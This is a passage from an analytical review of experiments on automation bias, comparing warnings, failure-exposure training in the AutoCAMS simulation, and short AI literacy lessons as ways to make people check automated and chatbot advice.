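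In *Aircrews and automation bias*, Mosier et al. (2001) tested similar measures on 48 professional pilots, who flew a simulator in two-person crews. Neither explicit training about automation bias nor prompts to verify had any measurable effect. The best predictors of a crew's performance were its performance on a control leg of the flight and the importance of each event. After a false report of an engine fire, pilots also remembered confirming signs that the instruments had never displayed, an error the researchers call phantom memory. This is a problem for any briefing that tells people to verify, because pilots who remember a confirming sign will believe they have complied.

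The pilots' result is weak evidence that briefings fail, because the 48 pilots formed only 24 crews. Even a simple comparison of 12 briefed crews with 12 others would have had less than an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in students. Airline pilots also learn from the start of their training to cross-check their instruments, so the briefing may have told them little new.

The best-briefed students made fewer commission errors than students with the usual instructions, but they still followed 43% of the wrong directives. The experiment with pilots was too small to rule out a similar reduction. Parasuraman and Manzey had these experiments to draw on when they concluded in 2010 that training cannot prevent automation bias. That conclusion is too broad, because the students' training was a short talk before a five-minute practice session. Its limited success is weak evidence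 about courses in which people practise catching a machine's errors.

### Warning people about a hiring dashboard

Researchers have since tried similar warnings with AI systems. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, nearly all students, to act as personnel managers. A dashboard rated ten applicants for a job, and each participant had up to ten minutes to choose the best five, then did the same for a second job. The researchers planted three errors in the ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister".

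All participants read a short description of the dashboard. One group also read that an AI system had produced the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. Another group read instead that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, and that they were responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about their reasons. Within each group, some participants saw a single percentage score for each applicant and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

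The warning about errors made people check more by some measures. For the first job, warned participants opened 15.2 pages of detail about the applicants, compared with 8.3 in the control group, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations. For the second job, they spent 32 seconds on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds in the control group. Altogether, four of 18 measures of checking rose significantly.

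The warning did not measurably improve participants' choices. Warned participants picked an average of 4.39 of the five best applicants for each job, while the control group averaged 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second. There is also no sign in these totals that the warning made people reject correct ratings, although Kupfer and colleagues did not count correct and incorrect ratings separately. The notice about responsibility did not significantly change checking or choices, though its readers reported feeling somewhat more responsible. Participants who saw a single score chose about as well as those who saw separate ratings.

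The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Every group already got more than four out of five right, which left little room for improvement. Participants who opened more pages of detail chose better applicants, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first job. If opening the pages caused the better choices, the extra checking would have improved the warned group's choices by about 0.3 standard deviations. An experiment with about 30 people per group would detect a gain of that size only one time in four.

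But some of the extra checking could not have revealed the planted errors, which participants could discover only in the applicants' profiles. For the second job, the chatbot transcripts were the only part of the dashboard that the warned group checked significantly more than the control group did. The warned group had been told to look at "all relevant information" but not what was relevant.

Warned participants also rated their own decisions 0.62 standard deviations higher than the control group rated theirs. Two of the four questions asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the ratings without checking them, so the scores partly reflect effort. Employers still have reason to worry about a warning that makes people surer of their decisions without improving those decisions.

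### Warnings in a simulated diagnosis

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) shows the drawback of a warning more clearly, because its three experiments separate the results for correct and incorrect advice. Participants imagined that they were clinicians and sorted tissue images into positive and negative for an invented disease. Each image showed a mixture of dark and light cells, and the majority colour determined the answer. A simulated AI system labelled 60 images and mislabelled the ten that had a particular 60-to-40 mixture. Participants then sorted 25 more images without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its systematic error.

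In the first experiment, one group of students read that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. The second experiment replaced the figures with a general caution that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment repeated that caution and added a group that worked without AI throughout. In the table, "trap images" are those with the mixture that the AI always mislabelled. The comparison images had the colours reversed and were about as hard, but the AI labelled them correctly.

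| Experiment and group | Errors on trap images, AI on | Errors on comparison images, AI on | Errors on trap images, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students): "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: no figure | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 2 (198 online participants): caution | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 2: no caution | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 3 (243 online participants): caution | 32% | 5% | 15% |
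| 3: no caution | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| 3: caution, but never any AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend that developers emphasise a system's error rate instead of its accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak. Students who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than those given no figure, but only in the second half of the assisted trap images. The error and accuracy wordings did not differ significantly in their effect. Vicente and Matute also cite an earlier finding by Kim and Song that giving people either an error or an accuracy figure made them less likely to accept an AI system's recommendations.

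The general caution reduced errors in the second experiment but had almost no effect in the third while the AI was on. Because Vicente and Matute used the same wording both times, the results can reasonably be combined. The precision-weighted average is a reduction of about nine percentage points in errors on trap images, with a 95% confidence interval from about one to 16. A caution of this kind probably helps a little, but a single experiment can easily show a large benefit or none.

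The caution barely increased how often participants rejected right advice. In the second experiment, warned and unwarned people made the same number of errors on the comparison images. Discrimination (*d′*), calculated from the group averages for the trap and comparison images, rises from about 2.1 without the caution to 2.5 with it, and the criterion (*c*) rises from about −0.5 to −0.3. The warned group was therefore somewhat more sceptical and better at telling right advice from wrong. In the third experiment, discrimination did not rise.

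Vicente and Matute were mainly interested in what happened after the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, people who had used it without a caution still made its characteristic error on 24% of the trap images, compared with 15% for people who had read the caution. This difference, which is the direct test of the caution, was not significant. Vicente and Matute conclude that the caution protected people from absorbing the system's bias because the unwarned group differed significantly from the group that never had AI, while the warned group did not. The second experiment gives better support for this conclusion, because the caution reduced errors across the whole task and its effect did not differ measurably between the assisted and unassisted parts.

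In the third experiment, working without AI reduced errors far more than the caution did. Participants made about 3.9 errors in the first 60 images with AI and no caution, 3.8 with AI and the caution, and 1.9 without AI. The caution therefore prevented about one error per 600 images. The task was so easy that people did not need the AI. Vicente and Matute reply that employers often introduce AI to save time or staff, even where it is no better than the people using it. A warning may then be the only protection available.

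### Expectation, effort and knowledge

A warning can make people expect errors, but most people in these experiments expected them anyway, and people who expect errors can still accept wrong advice in a particular case. Skitka's students thought the aid was less reliable than it was. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, participants who received no figure estimated the system's error rate at 22%, the closest of the three groups to the true 17%, but they followed its wrong advice most often.

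A warning can also persuade people to make an effort, which probably explains most of its benefit. Skitka tested this explanation by asking 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other. In 18 versions of the problem, the students read how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Since the students judged sensibly when they had both sources in front of them, Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people act before checking the other source. If so, a briefing that makes people check can prevent some of these errors.

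Checking a machine's advice helps only when people can recognise the right answer. In the simulated cockpit, the gauges were always correct. The tissue images showed the answer directly, and people without AI got 96% of the trap images right. These conditions are close to ideal for a warning, because a person who stops to check will usually reject wrong advice and keep right advice. The hiring task was closer to ordinary office work. Participants had to compare a profile with a list of job requirements and notice what was missing, and the warning gave no help with that.

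Someone who cannot check the advice can respond to a warning only by accepting less of it, which makes their decisions worse if the system is usually right. A warning can also do harm when it describes a fault the system does not have. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair. Vicente and Matute therefore recommend that warnings match a system's actual performance.

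An accurate error rate can help people decide whether to use a system at all, or whether checking its output is worth the time. But a clerk who learns that a system is wrong in one case out of five still has to check all five to find the error. The simulated AI in the tissue experiments failed on only one kind of image, and none of the warnings identified which kind. If they had, participants would have known where to look and could have skipped the other 50 checks.

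## Practice with a system that is made to fail

In failure exposure, a trainer makes a system err while people are using it, instead of telling them that it errs. The case for this is that people rarely see a reliable system fail in ordinary use. Someone who handles 20 cases a day with a system that errs once in 1,000 will wait about 50 working days for the first error, and may not notice it.

The psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran the main experiments. They used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Other researchers built the original version in the 1990s to study how stress affects complex work.

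### The spacecraft simulation

The participant supervises five subsystems that control conditions in the cabin, such as oxygen, pressure and temperature. They normally run by themselves, but occasionally a valve leaks or jams, or a sensor breaks. In the procedure described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), a master alarm then turns on, and the participant has to find the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant controls the damaged subsystem by hand. The alarm turns green if the choice was right. Otherwise it stays red, and the participant has to keep controlling the subsystem and try again.

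Participants also do two smaller tasks that divide their attention. They record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds, and they click an icon as fast as possible when it appears, about twice a minute.

An automated aid called AFIRA raises the alarm, identifies the cause and lists the steps to take. In its most automated version, it also carries out those steps once the participant confirms the diagnosis. The experimenters can set it to give no alarm during a fault, which can lead to an omission error, or to give the wrong diagnosis, which can lead to a commission error.

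Participants can catch both failures by checking the tank levels, the gas flows and a graph of recent changes in each subsystem. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it and disappears again after ten seconds, so the software can log every check.

The researchers compare these checks with a norm, the list of checks needed to confirm each diagnosis. In the 2012 version, the simplest faults need two readings and others three or four. The hardest need two readings and two test adjustments to the system. The verification score is the share of the necessary checks the participant completes before ordering the repair, so someone who opens three of four necessary readings scores 0.75. This is the kind of stated norm Moray argued for, but it assumes that every diagnosis should be fully checked, as the experimenters told participants to do.

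Before they first use the aid, participants spend a session of about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, so they can usually find the right answer when they reject the aid's. In one experiment, 13 of 14 people working without the aid correctly diagnosed the fault that the aid misdiagnosed for everyone else.

### Wrong diagnoses in training

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested failure exposure on 24 people in 2008. All of them were told that the diagnostic aid could fail, and some also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those who saw these errors checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who were only told it could fail.

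It is unclear whether they also made fewer commission errors. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the participants in this experiment, or five out of 24, followed a wrong diagnosis. If each group had 12 members, only a split of five to none would have been statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that failure exposure increases checking, but it was too small to show much about errors.

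### Missed alarms in training

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) made the diagnostic aid miss some faults instead. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one from the analysis for not following the instructions. They told everyone that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. During an hour of practice, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for one group. For the other group, it gave no alarm for two of the ten. The experimenters had participants write down every fault and gave them feedback every 20 minutes, so that nobody could overlook the misses.

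The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the 10th, handled the 11th and 12th correctly, missed the 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th. The published percentages for omission errors correspond to the numbers of people in the table.

| Measure in the test | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
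| Omission errors at the first missed alarm | 80% (8 of 10) | 18.2% (2 of 11) |
| Omission errors at the second missed alarm | 22.2% (2 of 9) | 18.2% (2 of 11) |
| Share of relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

At the first missed alarm, people who had experienced failures in practice did clearly better than those who had only been warned about them. The sample was small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 19 to 81 percentage points. Even a 19-point benefit would justify an hour of practice in a control room.

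It is less clear how the practice helped. The group that had experienced missed alarms during practice opened about a third more readings while the aid was silent, a difference that was only just significant. But the people who caught the first missed alarm had not checked measurably more beforehand than the people who overlooked it, so the extra checking may not be why the practice helped.

The gap between the groups had almost disappeared at the second missed alarm. The warned group had learned about as much from one real failure as the trained group had learned from its training. The 13th fault was probably not just easier to spot than the tenth, because the trained group did no better on it.

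The first-failure effect is the tendency for people to handle an automated system's first failure after a run of correct work much worse than they handle later ones. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment comparing first failures in which an aid gives wrong advice with first failures in which it gives none.

The first-failure effect also indicates when failure exposure is worthwhile. Exposure lets staff experience their first failure in a classroom, where it does no harm. They need this if the first failure at work could do serious damage, such as sinking a ship, or would go unnoticed. If that failure will be minor and obvious, they can learn from it on the job.

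### Why one kind of failure does not prepare people for another

Missed alarms in training did not change how people treated the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. At the end of the test, 17 of the 23 participants followed a wrong diagnosis, even though all of them had already worked through two missed alarms in the test itself, the second only one fault earlier.

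Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found the same limit in the opposite direction. People who had been given wrong diagnoses in training checked the aid's diagnoses more, but they did not look at the readings more while the aid was silent. This analysis was exploratory, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

Research on simple warning systems offers an explanation. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to alarms, distinguishes compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (taking no precautions while it is silent). False alarms mainly reduce compliance and missed alarms mainly reduce reliance, although researchers dispute how independent the two are. Someone using AFIRA may likewise trust its alarm and its diagnoses to different degrees.

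Bahner and colleagues regard this specific effect as a good sign, because people who can tell a machine's weak parts from its strong ones need not distrust all of it. This is a fair reading for missed alarms, since AFIRA's diagnoses had been perfect until the last fault. An older experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray found instead that distrust of one function of a system spread to others. The specific effect is less welcome for trainers, because a course that covers only one kind of failure may leave people unprotected against the rest.

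A later experiment with 45 people supports this worry. They trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control system that either worked perfectly, gave wrong diagnoses or missed faults. A week later, all of them met both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when they encountered a wrong diagnosis. Perhaps they had learned to watch for faults the system didn't report, and relaxed once it reported something. Wrong diagnoses also caused far more errors than missed faults.

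### One early failure and what followed

The strongest evidence that failure exposure reduces commission errors comes from a larger AutoCAMS experiment. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported it, and Manzey and colleagues reanalysed it in 2012. The 88 engineering students had practised diagnosing by hand and passed a test of that skill. The experimenters told them the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis.

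The aid's first diagnosis in the session was wrong for half the students and right for the other half. The aid then worked correctly until the end, when it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. Within each half, some students reached this final failure after five correct diagnoses and others after 20. The experimenters had told all of them to expect a longer session, so that nobody would be watching for a trick near the end.

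| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

A single early failure cut commission errors by about three quarters. The result is based on only 11 errors and is barely significant in an exact test (*p* = 0.049). The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 2 to 30 percentage points, so the benefit is probably real but could be small.

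Reichenbach and colleagues had expected each correct diagnosis to raise trust and make checking seem less necessary, and each failure to do the reverse. Failures had the stronger effect. Students who had met an early failure trusted the aid much less afterwards, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students who had met no failure were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five, so a longer run of good advice did not make them more careless, at least within two hours.

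Students who had met an early failure regained their trust in the aid but kept checking it more than the others did. Over the two-hour session, they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings when the aid was right, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not shrink measurably. They also did not take measurably longer to decide. This is close to what an employer would want from the training.

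Reichenbach and colleagues do not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so *d′* and *c* are unknown. The early failure probably improved discrimination because the readings, like the gauges in Skitka's simulated cockpit, always showed whether the advice was right. In jobs where the evidence is ambiguous, the same experience could easily make people reject more advice, whether right or wrong.

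### People who looked at the evidence and still erred

Some people in these experiments opened every reading they needed to check the aid's diagnosis and followed it even though the readings contradicted it. Bahner and colleagues found this in about a fifth of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis. In the other experiment that Manzey and colleagues published in 2012, 42 students each used one of three versions of the aid, which diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it got one wrong. Eighteen students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened all the necessary readings.

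Students who caught the error looked at each reading for longer than they had on earlier faults, apparently because something did not fit. Students who followed the aid went through the procedure but spent no longer than usual on each reading, which suggests they did not react to what the readings showed.

In the 88-student experiment, the experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided whether to accept the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong. They then asked which readings the student had opened and what these had shown. Of the 11 students who had followed the aid, six had not opened all the readings they needed. Of the five who had, three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. A fourth could not recall how two critical readings compared. Only the fifth remembered the contradiction, and he could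 give no clear reason for ignoring it. Of the 77 students who had rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall every reading they had checked.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. But the questions came after the decision, so some students may have seen the low flow and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had accepted. The airline pilots made a similar mistake when they remembered signs of an engine fire that their instruments had never displayed. The timing in the 42-student experiment favours inattention, because someone who noticed a contradiction and explained it away would probably have paused.

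Across the three experiments, about two in five commission errors came from people who had looked at everything necessary. This is a serious problem for courses that teach a checking routine and for employers who audit whether staff follow it. A lawyer can open every cited judgment, and have the software log it, yet miss that one says the opposite of what the chatbot claimed. One possible remedy is to have learners state, before they open a reading, what it should be if the advice is right. They would then have to compare two values instead of glancing at one. The AutoCAMS experiments did not test this.

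### How many failures to plant

In the AutoCAMS experiments, one wrong diagnosis or two missed alarms were enough to change behaviour. None of the experiments compared a few planted failures with many, so trainers have to weigh several risks when deciding how many to plant.

Too many failures during practice could teach people that a good system is unreliable. If the system fails in two of ten practice cases and one of 100 cases at work, and the stakes are equal, Peh and colleagues' formula puts the threshold for stepping in at 4 during practice and 99 at work. Someone who keeps using the practice threshold at work will reject a lot of good advice, unless the evidence is as clear as it is in AutoCAMS.

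Research by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), suggests that an aid may be worse than none once its reliability falls below about 70% to 75%. If more than a quarter of the practice cases go wrong, trainees may therefore be right to stop using the practice aid, even though their real system is far better. People also often already underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids.

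It is uncertain how long a bad first impression lasts. Trust in AFIRA recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), by contrast, a system's initial reliability affected people's trust, but their trust did not follow later changes in its reliability. Those participants received immediate feedback on their own performance, and trust fell in both groups. In the 45-person experiment on training failures, the differences in trust created by the training disappeared during the test. Most of these findings concern attitudes, however, and the AutoCAMS results show that people can keep checking a system after their trust in it has returned.

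The narrow effect of each planted failure is a reason to plant more of them. If every kind of failure needs its own example, a course on a system with five important kinds needs at least five examples. Keeping failures to 5% of the practice cases would then take at least 100 cases, which few employers will pay for. A more practical course would include the failures that could do the most harm and accept an unrealistically high failure rate during practice.

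The trainer should then tell people the system's real error rate. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), people searched for underwater mines with a system that sometimes raised false alarms. Those who knew its false-alarm rate trusted it more than those who did not. Their overall readiness to report a mine also stayed about the same whatever the rate, while uninformed people's readiness shifted with it. The experiment did not involve planted failures, but it suggests that an accurate figure can keep people from giving too much weight to the errors they see.

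Trainers should also plant failures that take work to check, because a failure that is obvious at a glance gives no practice in the checks people skip. In the 42-student experiment, participants completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults but 91.1% for the hardest, which also required test adjustments. Participants with the most automated aid were especially likely to skip those adjustments.

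### Moving the method out of the simulator

The AutoCAMS participants were engineering students, and the simulation made failures unusually easy to learn from. The readings contradicted every wrong diagnosis, and the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. Many real systems give neither clue. A radiologist who accepts a false "all clear" may not learn of the mistake for a year, and a clerk who forwards a chatbot's invented figure may never learn of it. Trainers in such jobs therefore need to reveal the errors they plant and show which evidence would have exposed them.

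Failures are also harder to sort into kinds with modern AI systems. With AFIRA, giving no diagnosis is plainly different from giving a wrong one. A medical imaging system can similarly overlook a tumour or mark healthy tissue, and the AutoCAMS results suggest that trainees should practise with both failures. A chatbot can invent a source, misquote a real one, omit an important exception or make an arithmetic mistake. Practice with invented sources might make people check only that each source exists. The AutoCAMS evidence makes it doubtful that this practice would also help them notice a missing exception, but results from a spacecraft simulation can't establish this for chatbots.

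Another choice is how much to tell learners before the failure happens. In *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions*, van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues (2024) varied this with 45 general aviation pilots, who practised diagnosing autopilot failures in a moving flight simulator. Some pilots had no foreknowledge or guidance, some had a little guidance, and others knew about the failures in advance and had full guidance. The training aimed to improve the pilots' understanding of the autopilot, not only to make them cautious. When a failure is announced, the instructor can explain each symptom as it appears, but the pilots do not have to notice the failure themselves. At work they would have to notice it before they could diagnose it, so a course that announces its early failures should include unannounced ones later.

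## General teaching about how AI works and fails

AI literacy teaching covers AI systems in general, so one lesson can serve a whole school or company. Unlike planting failures, it doesn't require the trainer to control a particular system. Researchers have tested versions ranging from a text that takes about four minutes to read to a 20-hour course for physicians.

### Knowledge about AI and the habit of checking it

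In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a test they wrote for teachers in Taiwan. It follows a common framework that divides AI literacy into four parts: understanding AI, using it, evaluating and creating with it, and ethics. In one question, teachers choose which of four tasks suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. The correct answer is brainstorming. A teacher could learn this from a slide without ever having caught a chatbot's mistake.

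Most courses mix knowledge with practical advice. They teach that a chatbot generates text by predicting the next word, that its training data contain biases, and that it sometimes invents facts. They also advise learners to check sources and ask again when an answer looks incomplete. That advice becomes a habit only if people practise it, and many short courses leave no time for practice.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviews 24 studies of how to measure competent use of AI. It separates knowledge of AI from checking its answers and from relying on them. Expertise in how AI works does not guarantee that someone will use its answers sensibly, and some people with little technical knowledge check them carefully.

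Knowing how AI works could still help people tell good advice from bad. Someone who understands that a chatbot produces likely text has a reason to doubt a precise citation more than a summary of a document they have just pasted in. But people can at best use this knowledge to identify the types of question on which errors are common, not the particular answers that are wrong.

### A four-minute text for Estonian students

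In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short text on final-year high school students. All the students read an introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. Half of them, chosen at random, then read how ChatGPT predicts words, how to write a good prompt and where it fails, with screenshots of real mistakes in maths, logic and history. The text also warned that ChatGPT sounds confident when it is wrong, and advised students to ask a question several times, request the reasoning and verify facts elsewhere. The taught group spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading, and the control group 0.9 minutes.

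The students then worked on eight puzzles from a maths competition for 7th and 8th graders. Each puzzle appeared beside a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Half of the answers were wrong. Students first decided whether to use that answer. If they declined, they chose from four other answers.

The analysis covered 36 students. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages, and *d′* and *c* come from the group averages.

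| Measure | Taught (19 students) | Controls (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63.2% (48 of 76) | 80.9% (55 of 68) |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 48.7% (37 of 76) | 55.9% (38 of 68) |
| Correct decisions to accept or reject | 57% | 63% |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Criterion, *c* | −0.15 | −0.51 |

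The rise in under-reliance was significant (*p* = 0.025), but the fall in over-reliance was not. If these results are taken at face value, the text made students more suspicious and somewhat worse at choosing which answers to reject. This would do more harm with a more accurate chatbot. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and acceptance rates had stayed the same, the controls would have made 77 correct decisions out of 100 and the taught students 62.

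The sample is too small to show whether the text helped. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on over-reliance runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the text may have prevented about half of the students' over-reliance or made it worse. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 28 points in over-reliance, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. The interval for under-reliance is also wide, from a rise of 2 points to a rise of 33. For *d′*, a rough calculation that treats every answer as independent gives a range from a fall of 1.0 to a rise of 0.3.

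The exclusions add to the doubt. After random assignment, Puppart and Aru dropped five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text. This rule could not apply to the controls, so it removed the least diligent readers from the taught group only.

Puppart and Aru doubt that the text caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because aversion should also have reduced over-reliance. But their results don't rule it out. If the text had changed only the criterion and left *d′* at 0.73, over-reliance would have fallen to about 42%. The observed rate was 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The decision times also fit a general change in readiness to accept answers. Students who took longer over wrong answers rejected more of them, and the same was true of right answers.

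The test also gave the students little chance to use what they had read. They saw a screenshot, so they could not ask ChatGPT again or request a fuller explanation. Working out the answer themselves was also hard. Across both groups, students rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then found the right one only 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The lesson they could most easily apply was that ChatGPT makes mistakes in maths, which gave them equal reason to doubt its right and wrong answers.

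The wording of the question may also explain some of the under-reliance. Students who wanted to solve a puzzle alone had to answer "no" to using ChatGPT's recommendation, which counted as rejecting it. Some of them may have been following the advice in the text, which ended with a reminder that ChatGPT is "a tool, not a replacement for thinking". Three quarters of the right answers that students rejected came from two puzzles, so a different selection of puzzles might have given a different result.

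### Other short lessons

An earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel, *A short-form AI literacy intervention can reduce over-reliance on AI* (2023), had a more encouraging result. Puppart and Aru report that its five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Greater suspicion alone cannot reduce under-reliance, so if the result holds, the text made people better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. The two texts took about equally long to read, so reading time does not explain why the results differ. The difference may be due to chance.

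In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin tested a more focused message, a short text warning participants that machine-learning models often do worse on cases unlike the data they learned from. Puppart and Aru report that this warning significantly reduced over-reliance. If people can recognise an unfamiliar case, they can learn from the warning which cases to doubt, which they could not learn from a general statement that AI makes mistakes. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (2022), Chiang and Yin varied whether a tutorial was interactive and whether it covered machine learning in general or the particular model. They found that a suitable tutorial helped some but not all people rely on the model more appropriately.

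A larger randomised experiment suggests why explaining how chatbots work may change people's behaviour without making it more accurate. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) assigned 604 people to watch one of three videos of under five minutes or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools, and the third presented them as companions. Participants then answered eight factual questions with help from an invented chatbot, Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contained an internal contradiction.

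People who had watched the machine video agreed with Theta 75.1% of the time, almost the same as the 75.8% among people who had watched no video. But when Theta contradicted itself, the machine video's viewers agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. They were paying more attention to a visible sign of trouble, as a teacher would hope. This could not improve their accuracy, because Chen and colleagues had designed the experiment so that contradictory answers were right as often as consistent ones. Rejecting more contradictory answers might improve accuracy at work, where an answer that contradicts itself must contain at least one false statement.

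Chen and colleagues chose questions outside common knowledge, so participants had no other good way to judge Theta's answers. Participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%). A lesson on how language models work cannot give people the facts they would need to check such answers.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a game instead of a video. Players acted as a language model in training, predicting the next word, imitating sample answers and choosing the replies that would earn the highest reward. A control group watched a video on the history of AI, so this is one of the few AI literacy experiments with a placebo lesson. Afterwards, a chatbot tried to persuade each of the 274 participants to donate to a charity, give money for no particular cause or book a featured hotel.

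The game reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (95% confidence interval 1% to 66%). Players were persuaded less often than controls in all three situations, including the appeal for charity, which Fan and colleagues classed as ethical. This looks more like general resistance than better judgment. Two findings weaken that interpretation. Trust in AI fell about equally in both groups, and among the people who paid, players gave more to the charity than controls did and less to the chatbot that had no cause. However, the payment results come from small subgroups, and the game may have changed who was in them. Since no choice in the experiment was right or wrong, the results can't show whether players became better at telling good advice from bad.

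### A two-hour workshop with practice

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school a two-hour workshop that explained how language models produce text and why they fail. The pupils then discussed faulty answers together and practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if needed.

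Two days later, the pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot. A control group that had not attended the workshop took the same test. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts were well specified, and three were underspecified, meaning they left out information the chatbot needed. Nobody told the pupils that some prompts were incomplete. The problems differed from the workshop exercises, so pupils could not solve them by remembering answers.

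| Measure | Workshop (76 pupils) | Controls (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Well-specified prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Follow-up questions after accepting an underspecified prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Discrimination between good and poor prompts, *d′* | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Average score for final answers (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils were significantly less likely to accept underspecified prompts and more likely to ask follow-up questions. Among pupils who had used the suggested prompts, those from the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. The rise in *d′*, which here measures how well pupils told good prompts from poor ones, was not significant (*p* = 0.15). It cannot be compared with the *d′* values for the Estonian students, which measure how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

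Clerc and colleagues found no difference in the pupils' general readiness to accept prompts, but they measured it with the index β, whose logarithm is *d′* multiplied by the criterion *c*. When *d′* is close to zero, β stays near 1 even if *c* changes. From the group averages in the table, β is about 0.8 for both groups, but *c* is about −0.62 for the controls and −0.35 for the workshop pupils. The workshop pupils had therefore probably become somewhat more reluctant to accept prompts in general.

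This reluctance seems to have done the workshop pupils little harm, because they knew what to do after rejecting a prompt. Their answers scored 1.6 points higher when they replaced a well-specified prompt with their own than when they accepted one, while control pupils' answers scored 4.3 points lower. The Estonian students, by contrast, had learned to doubt ChatGPT's answers but had no good way to improve on them.

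Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables, not randomly. Classmates share teachers and habits, so 116 pupils in a few classes provide less evidence than 116 pupils assigned individually, and the analysis did not allow for this. The groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but nobody had measured their ability in science. The control group also had no placebo lesson.

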